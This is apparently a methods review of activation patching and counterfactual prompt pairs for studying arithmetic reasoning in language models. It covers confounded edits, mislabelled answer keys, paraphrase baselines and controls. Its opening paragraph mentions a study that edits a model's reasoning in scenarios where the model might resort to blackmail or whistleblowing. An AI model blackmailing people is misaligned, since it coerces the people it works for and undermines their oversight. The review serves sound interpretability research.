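Hand-written reasoning may contain steps or wording the model would never produce, so a weak effect may be due to the unnatural text rather than the step being unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares inserted sentences in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were hand-written, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had almost no effect on the outcome. Effects were larger and more consistent when the model itself generated a sentence with the chosen meaning at that point in its reasoning.

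The experiment changed text rather than activations, and a sentence discouraging blackmail is very different from a subtotal. The arithmetic results above show that models can follow inserted numbers. Still, a researcher who finds that a hand-written step has no effect should repeat the test with text the model generated before concluding that the step is unimportant. The same caution applies to the standard endings patched in *From Reasoning to Answer*, since the researchers wrote them.

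Another option is to use the same response after both prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this with prompts of different lengths and defines each patch by its position in the response. Patching two groups of tokens together recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in a distilled DeepSeek model.

A fixed response aligns token for token across both prompts, but it can't fully suit both if the edit should change what the model writes. In Mia's problem, a solution containing 24 would contradict a question about packs of 9. The shared text would have to stop before the first number that depends on the pack size, which leaves only the opening words.

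For word problems, a researcher could instead sample many solutions to each version and keep a pair whose token lists differ only in the expected numbers. If the model sometimes writes "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 =" for one question and "4 × 9 = 36. 36 − 5 =" for the other, the texts align and the model generated both. This method favours short, formulaic solutions, so the researcher should report how many samples it took to find each pair.

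Hand-written pairs can then serve as a control. The researcher can compare the model's average log-probability per token on the hand-written and sampled texts to see how unusual the hand-written version is. If patching the total has its effect at the same layers in both sets, the result is less likely to depend on the wording. If patching has an effect only in the hand-written set, the fixed format may have created the mechanism the researcher found.

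## When the edit changes more than the intended fact

A pair of prompts can mislead researchers about the model even when the prompts align token by token and the model answers both correctly. The edit may have changed something besides the intended fact, or the answer key may be wrong. The effect may be no larger than an irrelevant rewording would cause, or it may hold only for the kind of question in the sample.

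### A second difference in the same edit

Cheng and colleagues wanted their operation pairs to differ only in the operation, but changing the verb often changes other things too. In one template, a relative sends someone more stuffed animals. In its partner, the owner gives some to a younger sibling. The total goes down instead of up, as intended, but the edit also changes who acts, moves the number two words earlier in its sentence, removes "more" and adds a sibling.

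The three multiplication and division pairs printed in the paper differ in a more regular way:

| Topic | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Glacier | It recedes so many inches daily. How much will it shrink? | It retreated so many inches. What was the daily average? |
| Server racks | Each rack uses so many kilowatts. What is the total? | The data centre used so many kilowatts. What was the average per rack? |
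| Spaceship shield | It blocks so many units hourly. How much can it block? | It blocked so many units. What was its average rate? |

Each multiplication problem describes the situation in the present tense, while each division problem uses the past tense and asks for an average. The word "average" is a fair cue for division, but tense is unrelated to the operation. A component that responds to the past tense would still separate these pairs as well as one that represents division.

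Cheng and colleagues reduced this concern by transferring an operation from a problem with letters to one with numbers, after which the patched model favoured the result of the transferred operation. The concern remains for division, because the transferred activation may still represent the past tense and the word "average" if most division templates share them.

A researcher can separate the two differences by crossing them:

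| | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense | The glacier recedes 12 inches daily. How much does it shrink in 3 days? (36) | The glacier recedes 12 inches every 3 days. How much does it shrink daily? (4) |
| Past tense | The glacier receded 12 inches daily. How much did it shrink in 3 days? (36) | The glacier receded 12 inches every 3 days. How much did it shrink daily? (4) |

Prompts in the same row differ in the operation, and prompts in the same column differ only in tense. The two prompts in a column have the same answer, so they have no recovery score, but the researcher can still report the raw change in the logit of "36" minus the logit of "4". If patching one layer shifts this difference by 3.5 on the operation pair and by 0.2 on the tense pair, the layer is unlikely to be responding mainly to tense. If the shift on the tense pair were 2, tense could account for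 more than half of the shift on the operation pair.

### A pair with its labels reversed

The same table of examples contains a pair about storage space whose labels are swapped. In the template labelled as addition, a drive has some gigabytes free, someone saves photos to it, and the question is how much space remains. In the one labelled as subtraction, cloud storage adds some gigabytes. With 20 gigabytes free and a change of 5, the first answer is 15 and the second is 25. The second question also asks for "the new capacity", which usually means the total size, but the text gives only the free space.

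This is one of seven template sets in the table, while the full dataset has 450. The researchers chose the seven as illustrations, so the error isn't reliable evidence of how common such mistakes are. A few reversed pairs also couldn't have produced the pattern of layers that Cheng and colleagues found across many problems and three models.

This error doesn't change the recovery score, so the score can't be used to detect it. Suppose the model answers both storage questions correctly, and the researcher follows the labels and measures the logit of "25" minus the logit of "15". The difference might be −4 on the supposed addition prompt and 3 on its partner. A patch that closes half the gap gives −0.5, so the recovery score is (−0.5 − 3) / (−4 − 3) = 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 with the right labels, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.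 The map of important layers stays the same, but the researcher will report that a patch restored addition when it restored subtraction.

The labels do matter when researchers expect a patch to produce a third answer. Suppose both prompts come from the storage templates, with the clean one labelled 5 + 3 and the corrupted one 11 − 7. According to these labels, transferring the clean prompt's operation should make the model calculate 11 + 7. But the corrupted prompt already describes 11 + 7, so a successful patch would make "18" less likely, and the pair would wrongly count as evidence against the effect.

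If only one label is wrong, both prompts have the same correct answer, so the recovery score is unusable.

The raw logit differences expose both kinds of error. The reversed storage pair has a negative value on the clean prompt and a positive one on the corrupted prompt. Filtering for correct answers would also remove the pair, but the faulty answer key would be counted as two model errors. When a model gives each prompt its partner's answer, the researcher should reread the questions before attributing the errors to the model. A second person can also solve each prompt without seeing its label.

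### Harmless rewording and wrong answers

*Fragile Reasoning* starts from edits that shouldn't change any answer. The researchers made 677 pairs from GSM8K test questions. In 341 of them they replaced all the characters' names, and in 336 they rewrote numbers, turning "$5" into "5 dollars" or "60%" into "60 percent". Three models then solved both versions with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The researchers counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the edited version:

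| Model | All pairs | Changed names | Rewritten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The denominator appears to be all the pairs, because Mistral's 305 flips are 45.1% of 677. Questions a model originally got wrong can't produce a flip, so the rate among those it got right must be higher. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the original questions or how many wrong answers became right. The second number would help show whether rewording simply disturbs borderline answers, in which case it should correct some errors as well as cause them.

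Scoring may account for part of the gap between names and numbers. The models had to write their answer after a marker, and a question that says "5 dollars" may lead a model to write "18 dollars" instead of "18". Cheng and colleagues removed units and currency signs before comparing answers. *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't describe such a step, so some flips could be differences in format.

To locate the failures, the researchers patched the first 60 flips for each model. One layer at a time, they replaced the edited question's activations with the original's wherever the tokens differed. This recovered the answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama (71.7%), 3 for Mistral (5.0%) and none for Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures are local and pass through a narrow bottleneck that a patch can interrupt, while the other two models' failures spread through redundant pathways.

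### Other explanations for 43, 3 and 0

The gap between 43 and 0 is far too large to be chance. The doubt is about what it measures.

Zero recoveries is a strange result for this kind of patch. If the prompts align, replacing every changed token before the first layer must restore the original answer, and doing so just after the first layer should come close. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, which included Llama 3 8B among its pretrained models, also found that early patches had larger effects at corrupted positions than at unchanged ones. In a 10-layer model trained for that study, the effect at the first layer was about 20 times larger. The study measured changes in a logit, not recovered answers, but its results make it hard to explain why early patches never helped Qwen.

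One possible explanation is misalignment. In both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, "5 dollars" takes one more token than "$5", and a new name can also have a different length. *Fragile Reasoning* refers to diverging token positions without giving a rule for matching them when the lengths differ. Two simple rules would have opposite effects:

- If the code patches only the edited words by position number, some vectors land on neighbouring words, and the patch may fail for that reason alone.
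- If the code compares the prompts position by position, nearly every token after the edit counts as diverging. The patch then copies most of the original prompt, and may restore the answer without locating anything.

Misalignment could therefore have lowered the figures for Mistral and Qwen or raised the one for Llama, but the paper doesn't establish either. Misalignment also isn't a complete explanation, since rewriting a price adds the same extra token for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

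Another possibility is that the old written solution stays in place after each patch. The models reason before they answer, and the paper doesn't specify whether they write a new solution each time. If they don't, the old solution's mistakes remain in the text, and restoring the question may no longer help.

The researchers' ablation results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that failures are spread out. They set the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero and checked whether the model returned to the correct answer. For Qwen, removing a single MLP layer did so in 29 of the 60 cases, and removing a single attention layer did so in 24. For Mistral, the attention figure was 27. It's odd that deleting one layer repairs so many failures if restoring one layer's clean activations can't repair them. Many of these answers may be borderline, so that almost any disturbance can make some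 of them correct again. Each case also had one chance to succeed for every layer in the model. A useful control would be to delete the same layers on questions that the models answered correctly and count how many answers become wrong.

The researchers also cite repair experiments as support. They added steering vectors to shift the activations towards their average on the original questions, which corrected 27 of 222 failures in Llama (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5.2%). The order of the models fits their account, but a two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for Llama against Qwen, so that difference could be chance. A repair rate of 12.2% is also low for failures that are supposed to pass through a bottleneck.

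A second finding, also confounded, is that the most likely token at intermediate layers began to differ earlier on flipped pairs than on stable pairs (at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 on average in Mistral). The flip rates imply that rewritten numbers make up about 70% of Mistral's flipped pairs but only a third of its stable pairs. The earlier divergence could therefore come from the type of edit, whether or not the answer flips. Comparing flipped and stable pairs within each edit type would show whether it does.

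The evidence supports a modest conclusion, that one patching procedure recovered many answers in one model and almost none in two others. To claim that the failures are local or spread out, the researchers would first have to show that the procedure can succeed in all three models. Two checks would help:

1. With no activations replaced, the patching code should reproduce the ordinary run. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, includes this check, and the probabilities matched exactly.
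2. On pairs of equal length, replacing all the changed tokens before the first layer should recover 60 cases out of 60.

If Qwen failed the second check, the fault would be in the code or the alignment. If it passed, the researchers could start from that layer and see how quickly recovery falls.

### The effect of an irrelevant edit

Even when the patching procedure is sound, any edit to the text might have had a similar effect to changing the intended fact. The same problem arises when researchers look only at a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first one alone doesn't show that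 the model was sensitive to gender in particular.

They describe every edit as a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles several changes. A researcher can't change a patient's gender in a prompt without also changing words, and a model may respond to the words. The same gender can also appear as a pronoun, a noun or an entry on a form, and each version could have a different effect, in which case there is no single effect of gender.

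Their solution is to compare each edit with a harmless one of the same size:

1. They calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes.
2. A language model paraphrases the original prompt, changing about the same share. The tolerance is half a percentage point, and after 50 failed attempts they take the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target.
3. They measure how much each edit changes the model's output for that prompt.
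4. They test whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase across prompts.

Larger paraphrases changed more answers. On one question about treating a patient at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the tokens. A one-word edit would therefore look harmless if compared with a rewritten paragraph.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to a published study of 100 medical cases, which had reported that models respond to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama models. Only 5 were significant, all for one model's response to more colourful language. None of the gender edits had an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

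Running the same prompt several times was too weak a baseline. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline.

The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the same question, although one of the five measures was barely significant (p = 0.046). In a separate test on short biographies, changing the subject to a woman shifted Qwen3 32B about half a logit towards "nurse" over "professor". The answer rarely changed, so counting changed answers would barely have shown this shift.

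A null result is harder to interpret. A paraphrase of a medical case may change its meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. With only 100 cases, the tests may also miss small effects. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean only that the tests did not distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not that the model ignores gender.

The name edits in *Fragile Reasoning* changed 18–27% of the outcomes, but the paper has no baseline of paraphrases that change as much of the text, so this may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Comparing name edits with number edits also requires matching their sizes, since the two kinds may change different shares of the text.

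Yang and colleagues measured outputs, but the argument applies equally to patching, where an irrelevant edit shows how large an effect the change of wording alone could produce.

### How the mix of questions shapes the circuit

Researchers usually average patching effects over many pairs, so the choice of pairs affects the result even when each pair is sound. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.

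They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B containing 5% of the model's connections, using addition alone, entity binding alone, or an equal mixture. They then calculated the usual faithfulness score for each circuit on both tasks:

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

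The circuit for each task didn't work on the other task's questions, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. Yet the mixture produced one circuit that scored well on both, and the high scores didn't show that the method had merged two mechanisms. About 28% of the merged circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

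This can also happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks, varying the sentence structure, the difficulty or the kind of words. They then took pairs of versions and tested whether the circuit from one still worked on the other, allowing for sampling noise. Over three models, this gave 136 comparisons:

| Result | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 43 |
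| Only one did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

Changing the position of the answer could be enough to make a circuit fail. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A failure to transfer in one direction doesn't prove that the model uses separate mechanisms, because the harder version of a task may need everything the easier one needs plus something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but not the other way around.

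These were all template tasks, and the versions within each were closely related. GSM8K pairs vary far more in their number of steps, topic and edited fact. If 80 pairs change a price and 20 change a duration, the average map will mostly reflect the price edits, and components that matter only for durations may fall below the cut-off. Selecting pairs by correctness can make the imbalance worse by removing more of one type than the other.

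Rai and colleagues propose grouping the questions before looking for a circuit. Their automatic version estimates how much each connection matters for each question, then clusters questions with similar patterns. It separated the mixed tasks completely. Within tasks, it put the two versions in different clusters in the seven comparisons where neither version's circuit had worked on the other. In the remaining comparisons, the structure of its circuits was no more consistent than that of circuits from random groups. Researchers therefore have to treat the clusters as hypotheses and test them against random groups of the same size.

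A researcher can first group benchmark pairs by known properties, such as the type of fact edited and the number of reasoning steps. If a circuit found on price edits also works on duration edits, and vice versa, it is reasonable to pool the two groups.

### Controls and the errors they detect

The problem about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, can show how the main controls work. The intended edit changes 50 minutes to 40, so the answer changes from 10 to 8. The examples assume a model that stores these numbers as single tokens, such as Llama 3:

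| Control | Example | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant edit of the same size | "Yesterday" becomes "Today" | Any small edit would have the same effect |
| Several edits of the same fact | 50 becomes 40, 55 or 100; "fifty" becomes "forty" | The effect depends on one number or spelling |
| Patching in both directions | Copy "50" into the 40-minute run, and "40" into the 50-minute run | The patch only repairs or damages the calculation, or a backup hides the effect |
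| Held-out wordings | "Babysitting pays Weng $12 an hour …" | The result belongs to one sentence pattern |
| Prediction of a third answer | Change the hourly rate as well as the minutes | The patch copies a finished answer, or a label is wrong |

For both the intended edit and the irrelevant edit, the researcher measures the logit of "10" minus the logit of "8", patches the same layers, and compares the two shifts item by item. The irrelevant edit should replace one token with one token so that the prompts stay aligned.

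A related control keeps the pair but patches in activations from a different item. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies how models handle words that a prompt has redefined, reports 50 such patches per model. They didn't restore the right answer's lead and often reduced it further, and the real patch did better than the best of them in every model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* varies the position instead. Patching the chosen tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. Neither control can detect an edit that changes more than the intended fact, because the real patch still carries every difference between the two prompts.

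If the number of minutes is edited in several ways, a component that tracks it should matter for each new value, and for "forty" as well as "40". If the component matters only when the new number is 40, the effect may come from that token. *Lost in Reordering* applies the same principle to word order, with five random reorderings of each GSM8K question in Hindi and Malayalam. In one Hindi test, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 76.3% to an average of 61.8%. The standard deviation between the reorderings was only 1.2 points, so one unlucky ordering can't explain the drop.

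Patching should work in both directions. Copying "50" into the 40-minute run should raise the logit of "10", and copying "40" into the 50-minute run should raise the logit of "8". If the second patch lowers the logit of "10" without raising that of "8", either the patch has damaged the calculation or the model has no firm answer to the edited question. If the second patch has no effect, a backup may be supplying the original number.

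The researcher should choose the layers or components on one set of wordings and report the scores on a held-out set with different sentence structures. Changing only a name would leave a confound such as tense in place. The researcher should also run the test in the other direction, because most of the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared worked in only one.

When an edit changes two facts, a patch can produce an answer that belongs to neither prompt. Suppose the clean prompt has a rate of $12 an hour and a time of 50 minutes, so the answer is 10, while the corrupted prompt has $24 and 40 minutes, so the answer is 16. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run should produce 24 × 50/60 = 20 if the activation carries only the minutes, and 12 × 40/60 = 8 if it carries only the rate. If "10" rises instead, the activation probably contains both facts or the finished answer. If "16"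 falls and none of the other three answers rises, the patch has probably just disrupted the calculation.
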